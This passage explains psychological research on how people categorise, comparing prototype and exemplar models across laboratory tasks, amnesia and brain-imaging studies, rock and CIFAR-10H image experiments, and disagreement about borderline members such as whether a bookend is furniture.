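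With longer training, the exemplar model fitted better. In a second experiment of 560 trials, the prototype model's early advantage appeared this time only in the categories with exceptions. Over the last three blocks, its misfit was 0.65 for those categories and 0.43 for the others, compared with 0.30 and 0.20 for the exemplar model. When Smith and Minda gave people small categories of four-feature items like Medin and Schaffer's, the exemplar model fitted better from the start.

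They think people learn the general tendency of a large category first and memorise its members later, because people can learn about the typical letters from every word in the category but see any particular word only once in 14 trials. Early in training, students kept assigning the exceptions to the wrong category despite the buzzer, as people would if they were comparing each word with an average.

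In 2000 Smith and Minda reanalysed 30 sets of results from the five-four task. They argued that much of the exemplar model's success there came from people's memory for the nine practised items, and that a model combining prototypes with some memorising could also account for the results. If so, the most heavily used task in the field shows that people can memorise nine figures, but gives little reason to prefer the exemplar model.

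### The exponent in the choice rule

Nosofsky and his colleague Safa Zaki replied in 2002 that Smith and Minda had confused two questions, what people store and how they turn evidence into an answer. The choice rule above makes people match probabilities. If 60 per cent of the summed similarity favours A, they answer A 60 per cent of the time. Someone more decisive would answer A nearly always. Exemplar theorists allow for this by raising each term to a power, γ (gamma):

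P(A | i) = S(i, A)^γ / (S(i, A)^γ + S(i, B)^γ)

With γ = 1, this is the old rule, apart from the b's. With γ = 3, a 60 per cent share of the similarity gives a 77 per cent chance of answering A, and as γ grows the person picks the better-supported category almost every time. Nosofsky and Zaki showed that an exemplar model with γ accounted for Smith and Minda's results.

Smith and Minda had already argued that γ, the power to which the exemplar evidence is raised, can make an exemplar model behave like a prototype model. An item's summed similarity to a category includes all the untypical features of the stored members, which always dilutes the exemplar evidence somewhat. Their example is the word coded 010000, in a category whose prototype is 000000. It shares 29 features with the seven members of its own category and 13 with the seven members of the other, so a rough exemplar calculation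 puts the evidence for the right answer at 69 per cent. It shares five features with its own prototype and one with the other prototype, which gives 83 per cent. Raising the exemplar evidence to a power sharpens it in the same way. Smith and Minda calculated that the exemplar model imitated a prototype model most closely with γ near 3 and a sensitivity near 2, and the values that best fitted their students early in training were 3.4 and 2.0.

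The warning about gamma is fair, but it also applies to the prototype model. If an exemplar model with this extra adjustable number can reproduce the answers of a person who uses prototypes, then a good fit for the prototype model on practised items can't show that the person used prototypes. Both sides had been fitting their models to the same answers about the same small set of practised words. Nosofsky and Zaki argued that the designs needed new items, and reported that when they added some, the exemplar model predicted people's answers better than the prototype model did.

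The models make different predictions for new items that are equally close to a prototype but have different neighbours. Seven of the 16 possible figures are not used in training in the five-four task. The table gives the predicted probability of answering A for four of them, again with a similarity of 0.2 per mismatch.

| New item | Prototype model | Exemplar model |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
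| 0011 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 1000 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| 0100 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The last two rows distinguish the models. Both figures differ from the B prototype on one feature, so a prototype model with equal weights treats them the same. The exemplar model treats them differently, because 1000 differs on one feature from 1010, a member of A, while no member of A is that close to 0100. An experimenter can look for this difference in people's answers without fitting either model, though a prototype theorist could still explain it by giving the first feature more weight than the second. For 1111, the models give the same answer and differ only in how certain that answer is. In large categories whose members cluster tightly around the middle, most new items are like 1111, so it makes little practical difference which model is right.

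All four of these figures recombine values people have already seen. The equations' predictions for items beyond the trained range are a separate problem.

### Patients who cannot remember the patterns

If people store categories as remembered cases, damage to memory for cases should harm classification. Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire tested this in 1993 with patients who had amnesia, a severe loss of the ability to remember recent events. The patients looked at distortions of a dot pattern and then judged whether new patterns belonged to the same category. They did about as well as healthy people on this task, but much worse at recognising dot patterns they had seen before. Knowlton and Squire concluded that the brain has separate systems for knowledge about categories and memory of particular items.

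Nosofsky and Zaki offered a different explanation in 1998, that both abilities draw on one store of blurred exemplars. In the exemplar model, a person recognises an item as old when its similarity to everything in memory, regardless of category, is high enough. Amnesia lowers the sensitivity c, which makes stored cases harder to tell apart. The numbers used above for forgetting illustrate the effect, with 0.1 per mismatch representing a healthy memory and 0.4 a damaged one.

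| | Healthy memory | Damaged memory |
|---|---|---|
| Total similarity, practised item 1010 | 1.23 | 2.47 |
| Total similarity, new item 1111 | 0.43 | 2.17 |
| Probability that new item 1111 is called A | 0.95 | 0.81 |

A person with a healthy memory finds the practised item almost three times as familiar as the new one and can easily tell them apart, but someone with a damaged memory finds them nearly equally familiar and is much worse at recognition. They still put the new item in the right category about four times in five, because the item only has to be closer to one group of cases than to the other, and blurring the memories does not change which group is closer.

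This calculation shows that a single store could produce the patients' results, so they don't prove that there are two. But it also predicts that the patients will classify a little worse than healthy people. Such a modest difference is easy to miss because patients with amnesia are rare and researchers test small groups.

### Looking for both in the brain

Because the prototype and exemplar models can predict the same answers, researchers have also compared them using brain imaging. Each model calculates how similar an item is to what the person has stored, and researchers can look for parts of the brain whose activity rises and falls with that similarity from one item to the next. At first, the imaging results disagreed, as earlier results had. Michael Mack and colleagues found in 2013 that the two models fitted people's answers about equally well, but only the exemplar model's similarity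 values tracked brain activity. Caitlin Bowman and Dagmar Zeithamova found in 2018 that the prototype model better matched both people's answers and their brain activity.

Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, designed a task to encourage memory for both prototypes and individual examples. In a scanner, 29 people learned about two invented species, Febbles and Badoons, from cartoon animals with eight features that each had two forms. Every animal they studied differed from its species' prototype on two features, which is close enough to encourage averaging. Participants saw each animal with its species name and made no response, a procedure that earlier work had linked to memory for individual examples. They took a test that included new animals after every two rounds of study, and a longer test at the end.

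Accuracy fell steadily with the animals' distance from the prototype, as both models predict. But during learning, people correctly classified 83 per cent of the animals they had studied and 77 per cent of new animals equally far from the prototype. A pure prototype model cannot explain this gap. By the final test, the gap had shrunk and was no longer statistically reliable.

In scans from the tests during learning, activity followed the prototype model in two regions, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low down in the middle of the front of the brain) and the front part of the hippocampus, and the exemplar model in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes towards the side of the head. The two earlier studies had pointed to the same regions, which makes it less likely that either result was a fluke. In the final test, only the prototype model correlated reliably with brain activity. But a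 correlation between activity and a model's similarity values does not show that a region stores a prototype. Bowman and her colleagues mention that prototypes might arise as a by-product when people retrieve several exemplars at once.

People's answers moved in the opposite direction from those in Smith and Minda's experiments. In the first half of learning, the two models fitted 66 per cent of participants about equally well, and by the final test the prototype model fitted better for 66 per cent. The procedures probably explain much of the difference. Smith and Minda's students had to classify the same 14 words correctly up to 40 times, so memorising them helped. Bowman's participants got no feedback on their answers and met different new animals in every test, so it helped to know what a Febble is generally like.

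### Clusters

Results that favour prototypes in one experiment and exemplars in another suggest that people may store something in between. SUSTAIN, a model that Bradley Love, Douglas Medin and Todd Gureckis published in 2004, stores clusters, each an average of several similar items. A category may have one cluster or many. The model begins with a single cluster. It adds each new item to the nearest cluster if that cluster gives the right label, and starts a new cluster if it doesn't.

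Wills points out that the two older theories are the extreme cases. A model with one cluster per category is a prototype model, and one with a cluster per item is an exemplar model. Smith and Minda's nonsense words fall between the two. The six regular words in a category would share a cluster near their prototype, and the exception, whose nearest cluster belongs to the wrong category, would get its own.

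There is some direct evidence that people store units larger than single items. Wills and colleagues (2006) taught people 16 A items and 16 B items, then swapped the labels of six items from each group and trained people on those 12 alone. Under some conditions, people then treated the other 20 items as if their labels had been swapped too. If people had stored a separate label for each item, relabelling one should have affected only that item or others very similar to it. People seem to have attached labels to groups of items and then changed the label for the whole group.

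Exemplar theorists can accommodate this result too. John Kruschke had suggested in 1996 that an exemplar model could include another layer, in which the stored cases point to a category and the category points to a label, so that a person can change the label in one step. But this model represents the category in addition to its members, and Medin and Schaffer's first assumption was that no such information affects the judgment independently of the remembered cases.

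## Rocks and photographs: testing the models on natural images

Psychologists who taught people to classify letter strings and four-feature figures knew exactly how the items differed because they had designed them. Nobody has a complete list of how photographs of birds differ, so a researcher must place each picture in a space of features before fitting a prototype or exemplar model. If the space is wrong, even the right model will predict people's answers badly.

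Natural images might also change which model does better. Experimenters usually designed their figures so that the prototype and exemplar models would disagree, often by making categories with scattered members. Exemplar models handle such categories well because each stored case can draw similar items into its category. The members of natural categories such as birds and trucks may not be so scattered.

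Researchers can get a space for natural objects by asking people how alike the objects are and working it out from the answers, or by taking one from a neural network trained to label pictures.

### A space for rocks

Robert Nosofsky's group at Indiana University studied how people classify rocks. Types of rock have good and poor examples and fuzzy boundaries, as everyday categories do, but few people know them, so the experimenters could control which examples each person had seen. Their set has 360 photographs, 12 for each of 30 types such as granite, marble and sandstone.

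*Training Deep Networks to Construct a Psychological Feature Space* (Sanders and Nosofsky, 2020) describes how the group built the space. Participants made 198,555 judgments of how similar two rocks were, and multidimensional scaling turned these judgments into a position for each rock. The group settled on eight dimensions. Seven have a fairly clear meaning: lightness, grain size, roughness, shininess, how organised the rock looks, how vivid its colour is, and red against green. The eighth has something to do with shape.

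This method requires a lot of judgments. The 360 rocks form 64,620 pairs, so most pairs got only one or two judgments and many got none. A set of 1,000 rocks would have 499,500 pairs.

Similarity ratings also miss features that people use when they classify. People learning to name rocks notice the holes in pumice and the shell-shaped dent where obsidian has chipped, but they tend to ignore these features when asked how alike two rocks are. After the eight dimensions proved too few to explain people's answers, Nosofsky's group had other participants rate such features directly and added them to the space. Adding them at that stage makes the exemplar model's success with the enlarged space a little less impressive, but it doesn't bias the comparison with the prototype model, which used the same space.

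Geologists also sort rocks into three large classes, igneous, metamorphic and sedimentary, by how they formed. *On Learning Natural-Science Categories That Violate the Family-Resemblance Principle* (2017), an earlier study by the group, suggested that these classes are scattered across the space. Obsidian is igneous and anthracite is metamorphic, but both are shiny and black, and people who had to learn both types confused them. People learned scattered classes better when they learned the smaller types at the same time, but they learned compact classes better without the smaller types. This would be expected if people compare new rocks with something more specific than a class average, because the average of a scattered class resembles few of its members.

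### New rocks and near copies

Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar (2020), in *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, taught people ten types of igneous rock under conditions that earlier researchers thought would favour prototypes. Each type had nine examples, a large number for this research, and participants took one test straight after training and another a week later. In training they tried to name each of the 90 photographs six times and were told the right answer after every attempt. Of the 67 people who started, 58 came back for the second test.

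In both tests, people saw the 90 training rocks, 30 new rocks and 30 near copies. The experimenters made each near copy by slightly lightening or darkening a training photograph, rotating it and trimming its edge to change the outline. People could still easily tell the copy from the original. All three kinds of item were, on average, about equally far from the prototypes.

People did best on the training rocks, next best on the near copies and worst on the other new rocks, both the same day and a week later. A pure prototype model predicts no such differences. A prototype model with rote memory for some training items, like the one Smith and Minda proposed, explains why people did well on the training rocks. But it still predicts no advantage for near copies, because in this model memorising a photograph helps people classify only that photograph.

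The researchers then fitted all three models to the probability of each of the ten answers for each rock. They scored the models with the Bayesian information criterion, which measures misfit and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar | 39,952 | 46,921 |
| Prototype with rote memory | 41,090 | 47,350 |
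| Prototype | 45,304 | 49,461 |

These gaps look enormous because each score adds up misfit over about 26,000 answers. On average, the exemplar model gave each answer people chose a probability about 11 per cent higher than the prototype model did. A week later the advantage was about 5 per cent. The exemplar model's advantage over the prototype model with rote memory was about 2 per cent on the day and 1 per cent a week later.

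The near copies are the best evidence here for exemplars, because people had not seen them before and so could not have memorised them. They also unusually favour the exemplar model, since each one resembles a picture the person had studied six times. The 30 other new rocks are more like what a geology student will meet in the field, and people classified those more accurately than the exemplar model predicted. The prototype model also underestimated people's accuracy, and by more in most categories. Nosofsky and colleagues tried a model that compares new items with both exemplars and prototypes, but it fitted only slightly better and still underestimated people's accuracy. They think the space still lacks some of the features people discover while learning, which is plausible given what happened with pumice and obsidian.

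### Borrowed features

Sanders and Nosofsky also tested the less laborious way of getting a space. They took ResNet50, a network trained on more than a million everyday photographs, and described each rock by the 2,048 numbers the network computes just before it assigns a label. They then taught 125 people to identify types of rock from 120 new photographs, and fitted the same exemplar model to the learners' answers using different spaces.

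The model explained 90 per cent of the variation in the answers when it used the space built from people's ratings. It explained only 78 per cent when it used the network's numbers, and 80 per cent after the researchers reweighted those numbers to match similarity ratings of the older rocks. When they instead trained the network to predict a rock's position in the human space, the model explained 88 per cent. So once people have rated a first batch of rocks, a network can place new ones where people would put them, without more similarity ratings. The network that produced the original numbers had never learned to tell types of rock apart, and the researchers accept that training it to do so might produce better features.

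### Ten thousand small photographs

Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, used borrowed features on a much larger scale. They took their pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs that engineers use to test image classifiers. Each photograph is only 32 by 32 pixels and belongs to one of ten categories: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck.

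About 2,570 people each classified 200 photographs by clicking on one of the ten labels. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgments of 10,000 photographs, or about 50 per photograph. People chose the official label 95 per cent of the time on average, but for one photograph only 9 per cent did. They most often confused cats with dogs, deer with horses, and automobiles with trucks.

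The researchers described every photograph in five ways. The simplest description was the raw pixels, and another came from a standard hand-written procedure that records the directions of edges. The other three came from neural networks. One network had learned to generate images without seeing any labels, while AlexNet and DenseNet had learned to label 50,000 other photographs from the same collection. The researchers used each description to fit several prototype and exemplar models to people's answers.

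The choice of space mattered much more than the choice of model. Every kind of model predicted people's answers well in the spaces from AlexNet and DenseNet and poorly in the other three. Within a given space, the better prototype models did about as well as the exemplar model. The study's 2019 draft, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks*, said that simple prototype models "outperform" exemplar models, but the published version says that they perform comparably.

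The prototype and exemplar models improved on the networks' own outputs mainly for ambiguous photographs, where people disagreed and the models better predicted the spread of their answers. When nearly everyone agreed that a picture showed a ship, DenseNet's outputs already matched their answers well.

Nosofsky and colleagues objected to the draft partly because they doubted that a network's internal values are the basic features from which people build objects. They also pointed out that the best prototype models had ten times as many adjustable parameters as the exemplar model. This second objection applies to the prototype model with separate feature weights for each of the ten categories. The published study also includes a prototype model that shares one set of weights across all ten. That model has about as many parameters as the exemplar model with attention weights and performed about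 as well.

Their third objection is harder to answer. Nobody knows which birds and trucks the participants had seen before, so the models had to use other photographs in place of their memories. This probably handicaps the exemplar model more than the prototype model, because the average of a thousand bird photographs will be similar whichever thousand one picks, while the birds nearest to a new picture will depend on the choice.

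### Why extra features help prototypes

Battleday and colleagues think that prototype models do better on photographs than in the laboratory partly because describing photographs takes many more dimensions. Suppose that category A contains small dark things and large pale things, while B contains small pale things and large dark things. The two categories have the same average size and shade, so a prototype model cannot tell them apart, although an exemplar model can. If the As are also shiny and the Bs are dull, the averages differ on shininess, and a prototype model that takes it into account will classify everything correctly. A description with hundreds of features is more likely to include one that separates the categories in this way.

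The researchers' simulations supported this reasoning. For complicated categories with few dimensions, the exemplar model's advantage over the prototype model grew with the number of training items. With many dimensions and many training items, the two models were equally accurate. When the simulated categories were simple clusters, the prototype model did well with any number of dimensions.

From this, the researchers suggest a way to reconcile the two sets of results. People may spend years learning features that make natural categories easy to separate, so that a simple comparison is enough. An experimenter's invented categories may cut across those features, and people would have to learn more complicated boundaries. The researchers didn't test this idea directly with the photographs, because they measured adults' answers and never observed anyone learning features.

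Another problem is that AlexNet and DenseNet were built to make categories separable by simple boundaries, so we would expect prototype models to work well in their spaces. The researchers reply that prototype models also matched the exemplar model on raw pixels and edge directions, which were not designed to separate categories. But every model fitted poorly in those spaces, so the tie is weak evidence about how people classify.

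### Birds and planes

The same group had reported a result favouring exemplar models two years before the draft. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations*, analysed 302,778 judgments of whether a small photograph showed a bird or a plane. The people who collected the judgments had chosen the photographs by a method that favours uncertain cases. The image features came from a version of AlexNet.

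An exemplar model with attention weights predicted people's answers best, with a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.70 for the best prototype models. Half of the participants' answers predicted the other half's at 0.77, which is roughly the highest correlation any model could reach. Per answer, the exemplar model's advantage over the best prototype model was about 1 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for the rocks on the day of training. With a gap this small, it isn't surprising that the models' ranking changed when the researchers moved to ten categories and a less selective set of photographs.

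They also tried reweighting AlexNet's features to match people's similarity ratings. This helped some of the simplest prototype models but made the best models worse. The exemplar model with attention weights fell from 0.73 to 0.60. The researchers suggest that the reweighting removed features that people ignore when they judge similarity but need when they classify, which is what Nosofsky's group found with rocks.

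### Training on the spread of answers

Engineers normally train a classifier with one correct label per picture. CIFAR-10H makes it possible to train on the whole spread of human answers instead. Suppose that 60 per cent of people call a blurry picture a dog and 40 per cent call it a cat. The usual measure of a network's error is

error = −(h₁ ln y₁ + h₂ ln y₂ + …)

where each h is the share that a label should have and each y is the share that the network gives it. If the training label is simply "dog", a network that gives "dog" 98 per cent has an error of 0.02, and one that gives it 60 per cent has an error of 0.51. Training therefore pushes the network towards certainty. If the target is the human spread, the 98 per cent network has an error of 1.58 and the 60 per cent network an error of 0.67. Now training pushes the network to be as unsure as people are.

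Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained networks on the spread in 2019, and Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020) summarise the results in *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*. These networks were better at predicting people's uncertainty about new photographs, and their accuracy carried over to several harder sets of images. They also resisted adversarial attacks, which are small changes to a picture designed to make a network mislabel it. A plausible reason is that the spread contains more information than the label. For example, it can show that a particular dog looks rather like a cat and not at all like a ship.

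The images in CIFAR-10H are small and blurry, which is the main reason people disagree about them. People agree on what counts as a dog, and a sharper photograph would usually settle the disagreement.

### Networks with prototypes or exemplars inside

In all of these studies, the researchers fixed the features first and then fitted a prototype or exemplar model to them. Singh and colleagues trained the features together with the categories, each represented by a set of points called centres. These centres replaced the final step of an ordinary image network. The network turns a picture into a position in its feature space and scores each category by how close the picture is to that category's centres.

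As with SUSTAIN's clusters, one centre per category gives a prototype model, and one per training picture (5,000 per category) gives what the researchers call an exemplar model. They also tried numbers in between. They trained every version on single correct labels, then used the error formula above to measure how far its outputs were from the human spreads in CIFAR-10H. Here are the average errors over ten training runs for two network designs.

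| Final step | All-CNN | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| One centre per category | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Several centres per category | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 5,000 centres per category | 0.57 | 0.74 |

All the versions with centres, though trained without any human disagreement, matched people better than the ordinary networks. For comparison, a ResNet that Peterson and colleagues trained further on the human spreads reached 0.35. The ordinary networks and those with centres were about equally accurate, at roughly 90 to 92 per cent, so accuracy does not explain the better match to people.

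The prototype and exemplar versions were again almost level. For All-CNN, about ten centres per category matched people best, which suggests the best description may lie between the two theories, closer to prototypes. But the researchers tried many numbers of centres and reported the best, which gives the middle option some advantage, and with ResNet it did no better than a single centre. The "exemplars" also differ from the stored memories in Medin and Schaffer's theory. Each centre starts where the untrained network puts one training picture, but training can then move it anywhere, so it may end up matching no picture the network has seen.

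## Is a bookend furniture? Disagreement about borderline items

People who disagree about whether a bookend is furniture already know what a bookend is, so a closer look at one does not settle the question the way a sharper photograph may settle whether an animal is a dog or a cat.

### Two sessions, a month apart

In *Natural categories*, Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked 30 students whether the item belonged to the category in each of 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, and repeated the questions in a second session. Another 24 students rated how typical the items were. The first group disagreed with one another about items of middling typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers about these items between sessions.

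In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (2019), Verheyen, White and Égré found that students disagreed with the majority on 17 per cent of the questions and changed their own answers on 12 per cent when asked again a month later. Both figures include easy items such as chairs and cucumbers, so the rates for borderline items are higher.

Comparing how many people disagree about an item with how many change their own answer when asked again shows where the disagreement comes from. Suppose that 60 per cent of people say chess is a sport and 40 per cent say it isn't. Hampton points out that each person might have a firm opinion, or each might be unsure and say yes with a probability of 0.6. If all the opinions are firm, nobody will change their answer in a second session. If everyone is unsure in the same way, 48 per cent (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) will.

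If a share q of people give the minority answer and everyone is equally unsure, a share 2q(1 − q) should change their answer when asked again. This is at least q, because q is at most one half. So if all the disagreement came from shared uncertainty, at least 17 per cent of answers should have changed, but only 12 per cent did. Some of the disagreement must therefore reflect lasting differences between people, unless the students remembered many of their first answers and repeated them.

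### Does a purpose settle the question?

Perhaps the question is hard only because it doesn't specify the purpose of the classification. Someone might count a television as furniture when designing a living room but not when planning the electrical outlets. The psychologists Nick Braisby and Bradley Franks argued that people have several well-defined concepts for different purposes, and that they pick one more or less at random when an experimenter gives no context. If so, people should agree more, and change their answers less, when they know the purpose.

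Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006), in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, tested this with 60 students at the University of Chicago. The students judged 24 items in each of eight categories twice, three to four weeks apart. One group got no purpose for the task. Another got practical purposes, such as organising a department store's stock list so that staff would find things where they expected them. A third got technical purposes, such as advising a government agency on a regulation that would affect vegetable farmers across the country.

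| Purpose | Answers against the majority | Same answer at retest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 90% |
| Practical | 17.1% | 91% |
| Technical | 18.0% | 89% |

The group given no purpose disagreed and changed their answers about as much as McCloskey and Glucksberg's students had. The purposes made no reliable difference, and the experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected a difference of five percentage points.

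The students in the first experiment might have ignored the stories, so 40 new students in a second experiment explained the situation out loud and spent a minute describing how they would decide before they answered. Those with technical purposes disagreed more than in the first, 21 per cent compared with 18 per cent.

The department store was the one exception. Students were less likely to call refrigerators and dishwashers furniture than the items' typicality would suggest, apparently because stores sell them in a different department. For tools, the store scenario also reduced disagreement and made people's answers more consistent. People already knew how stores classify items, whereas they had to work out a classification for the other purposes. This is only one scenario, but it suggests that a purpose helps most when people already know a classification that goes with it.

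People also disagreed more about some kinds of category than others. In the first experiment, 14.6 per cent of answers went against the majority for fruits, vegetables, fish and insects, compared with 21.2 per cent for sports, sciences, tools and furniture. In 1987 the psychologists Barr and Caplan distinguished features a thing has on its own, such as an insect's six legs, from features that depend on its relations to other things, such as what people do with a tool. They found that membership was more graded in categories that people describe mainly by such relations, which may explain the difference.

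### A threshold on similarity

Hampton's threshold model explains why people disagree most about items that are moderately similar to a category's prototype. In this model, a person says an item belongs to the category if its similarity to the prototype is above a threshold. The threshold varies between people and between occasions, but only within a certain band. People always accept items above the band and reject items below it, but their answer for an item inside the band depends on where the threshold is at the time.

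The probability of a yes therefore rises along an S-shaped curve as similarity increases. Hampton gives a simple formula for such a curve. Let S be the item's similarity, L and H the bottom and top of the band, and T its midpoint:

P(yes) = 2 × ((S − L) / (H − L))²  if S is between L and T

P(yes) = 1 − 2 × ((H − S) / (H − L))²  if S is between T and H

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, a chair's similarity to the furniture prototype is 9, a bookend's is 5 and a cucumber's is 1. Lenient people have thresholds between 2 and 6, clustered around 4, and they call the bookend furniture with probability 1 − 2 × (1/4)² = 0.875. Strict people have thresholds between 4 and 8, clustered around 6, and they call it furniture with probability 2 × (1/4)² = 0.125. The two groups usually give opposite answers about the bookend, though they agree on how similar it is to furniture. Everyone in both groups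 says yes to the chair and no to the cucumber. Within either group, about 22 per cent of people would change their answer about the bookend in a second session.

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, fitted an S-shaped curve to McCloskey and Glucksberg's published results for 482 items. He first shifted the typicality ratings in each category to allow for differences between the lists. On the fitted curve, 12 per cent of people accept an item as a category member if its typicality is 3 out of 10, 50 per cent if it is 5.1, and 86 per cent if it is 7. The predicted and actual percentages correlated at 0.93. Clear members and non-members make a high correlation easier to get, but it was still 0.85 for the 324 items that between 5 and 95 per cent of people accepted.

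This is good evidence that people use much the same information to rate typicality and to decide membership. It does not favour prototypes over exemplars, because similarity to remembered cases could produce the same curve, as Hampton accepts.

### Tomatoes, whales and orange juice

In 36 cases, the percentage of people who accepted an item was far from the curve. These are some of them.

| Category | Accepted more often than predicted | Accepted less often than predicted |
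|---|---|---|
| Fruit | tomato, olive | orange juice |
| Fish | lamprey | whale, porpoise, seal |
| Animal | sponge, yeast | egg, cocoon |
| Disease | schizophrenia, depression | fever, heart attack |
| Furniture | none | stove, refrigerator, sewing machine |

To find out why, Hampton asked 20 other students about every item. They marked words and things they did not know, and rated each remaining item as clearly a member, a member "only technically speaking", "technically speaking" not a member, or clearly not a member. They also marked items that were really part of a member or associated with one, as orange juice is with fruit, and items that fit better in another category.

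Most of the exceptions were systematic. People gave unfamiliar things such as lampreys low typicality ratings but still accepted them as members. They accepted technical members more often than their typicality predicted, and look-alikes such as whales less often. Parts and associates got high typicality ratings because people connect them with the category, though few would call orange juice a fruit. A better alternative category reduced acceptance only for manufactured things, perhaps because a stove can be both an appliance and a piece of furniture.

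Whales and tomatoes are the most awkward cases for the threshold model. If people compared items with the prototype in the same way when judging typicality and membership, a more typical item could never be a less likely member. Hampton suggests that people weight features differently in the two judgments. Having four wheels helps to make something a typical car, but being able to carry people matters more for whether it is a car. He also imagines asking how typical Sydney is as an American city. A sensible person would compare Sydney with typical American cities and overlook its being in Australia, because location does not distinguish one American city from another. Hampton calls this account speculative. Letting the weights vary also makes the model harder to refute, since a theorist who can choose new weights for each question can explain almost any result.

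People sometimes disagreed even when they thought that biology should decide the answer. For sharks, stingrays, lampreys, seahorses and tadpoles, some students said that the animal was a fish "only technically", and others said that technically it wasn't one. They seem to have believed that there was an expert answer without knowing what it was.

These exceptions could also provide a harder test for language models than the one Shani and colleagues ran in 2025, which compared distances between a model's word embeddings with people's typicality ratings. Besides typicality ratings, McCloskey and Glucksberg published the share of students who accepted each item as a category member. To predict those shares, a model would have to place whales close to typical fish and still predict that most people don't count them as fish.

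### Chess, hiking and darts

The threshold model assumes that everyone judges items by the same criteria. Verheyen, White and Égré use chess and hiking to show how this assumption could fail. If one person thinks sports are competitive and game-like, and two others think they require physical effort, the first calls chess a sport and the others don't. Those two may still disagree about hiking if only one of them finds it strenuous enough.

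The disagreement about hiking between the two people who care about effort is an example of degree vagueness, which is uncertainty about how much of an agreed property an item needs. The disagreement about chess is an example of criterial vagueness, which is uncertainty about which properties decide membership.

Researchers can tell whether people differ in strictness or in the criteria they use from the pattern of their answers. If everyone decides what counts as a sport by how much effort it takes, and hiking takes more effort than darts, then anyone who accepts darts should also accept hiking, however strict or lenient they are. If many people accept darts and reject hiking while many others do the reverse, they can't all be using the same scale.

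Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, looked for such patterns in the answers of 250 students at the University of Leuven in Belgium. The students judged 24 items in each of eight categories. A mixture model, a statistical model that looks for hidden groups in data, sorted the students by their answers without being told which criteria might exist. Within each group, the probability that a person accepts an item is

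P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(β − θ)))

Here β is how well the item meets the group's criterion, θ is the person's threshold, and α sets how steeply the curve rises. People in the same group share the β's but differ in θ, so differences in θ represent degree vagueness, and differences in β between groups represent criterial vagueness.

For sports, the model gave two groups of almost equal size. The β's were 0.38 for darts and −1.25 for hiking in one group, and −0.95 for darts and 0.45 for hiking in the other. The table shows the results for people with a threshold of 0, with α set to 1.

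| Item | Group that favours darts | Group that favours hiking | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darts | 59% | 28% | 44% |
| Hiking | 22% | 61% | 42% |

Neither group treats darts and hiking as about equally borderline, although the last column alone gives that impression. Raising the threshold to 1 for the group that favours darts would reduce its figures, but darts would still lead hiking by 35 per cent to 10 per cent.

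The model also found two groups for fish, insects and tools, and three for sciences. For furniture, fruits and vegetables, a single group described the answers best. So when people disagree about a bookend, they probably have a similar idea of what furniture is like but differ in how closely a thing must fit it. But the method penalises extra groups heavily, so it could have missed a small minority with a different idea of furniture.

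The two groups' β's were also similar, correlating at 0.91 for sports and 0.73 for fish, the category where they differed most. People can use different criteria for sport without noticing, because they agree about clear cases such as tennis.

### Changing the criterion

Until recently, psychologists explained a person's change of answer by a shift in the threshold. They allowed that different people might use different criteria but assumed that each person kept to one. Verheyen, White and Égré tested that assumption by asking 60 first-year psychology students at Leuven to judge 132 mostly borderline items twice, about a month apart. Three of the categories were ordinary: fish, sports and tools. The others were ad hoc categories, made up for a particular purpose: things to save from a burning house, ways to get from Brussels to London, and things to hunt with.

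On average, students changed 16 per cent of their answers for the ordinary categories and 19 per cent for the ad hoc ones, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Switching from yes or no to "unknown" also counted as a change. Everybody gave the same answer twice for only eight of the 132 items: goldfish, trout, skiing, swimming, tennis, axe, hammer and, in the burning-house category, people.

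To see whether students had changed criterion, Verheyen and colleagues entered each student's two sessions into the mixture model as if they came from different people, then checked whether the model put both in the same group. For 73 per cent of the students, it put the sessions in different groups for at least one category.

That figure makes switching sound more common than it was. Each student had one chance to switch in each of six categories, and the researchers' counts add up to 67 switches out of 360 chances, or about 19 per cent. If every student had a 19 per cent chance of switching in each category, about 71 per cent of them would switch at least once. The results therefore suggest that most people usually keep the same criterion but sometimes change it.

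Even 19 per cent is probably too high for categories in general. The researchers chose these six because earlier studies had found two groups of people for each, and they say this choice probably overstates how common criterial vagueness is. The earlier analysis had found no second group for furniture, fruits or vegetables. A few careless answers could also move a student to the other group in the model, although most students who switched clearly fitted one group in the first session and the other in the second.

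Still, it makes sense that a person would have more than one criterion available. Someone choosing how to travel from Brussels to London may want comfort one day and speed another. "Fish" can mean what a zoologist studies or what a restaurant serves, and McCloskey and Glucksberg had suggested that people move between such senses.

### Confidence and "don't know"

Koriat and Sorka (2015), in *The construction of categorization judgments*, propose that people decide whether an item belongs to a category by thinking of a few clues, each of which favours yes or no, and going with the majority. Someone deciding whether an olive is a fruit might compare it with an apple, then with a green prune, and then try to remember where the supermarket keeps olives. When Koriat and Sorka asked nine people whether an egg is an animal, the participants listed considerations ranging from its DNA to the fact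 that strict vegans won't eat it.

In this account, people draw on much the same pool of clues, but each person thinks of a different few. Suppose that 70 per cent of the clues about olives favour yes and that a person thinks of seven. Most of those seven will favour yes about 87 per cent of the time. The same person may think of different clues a month later, so about 22 per cent of people would change their answer.

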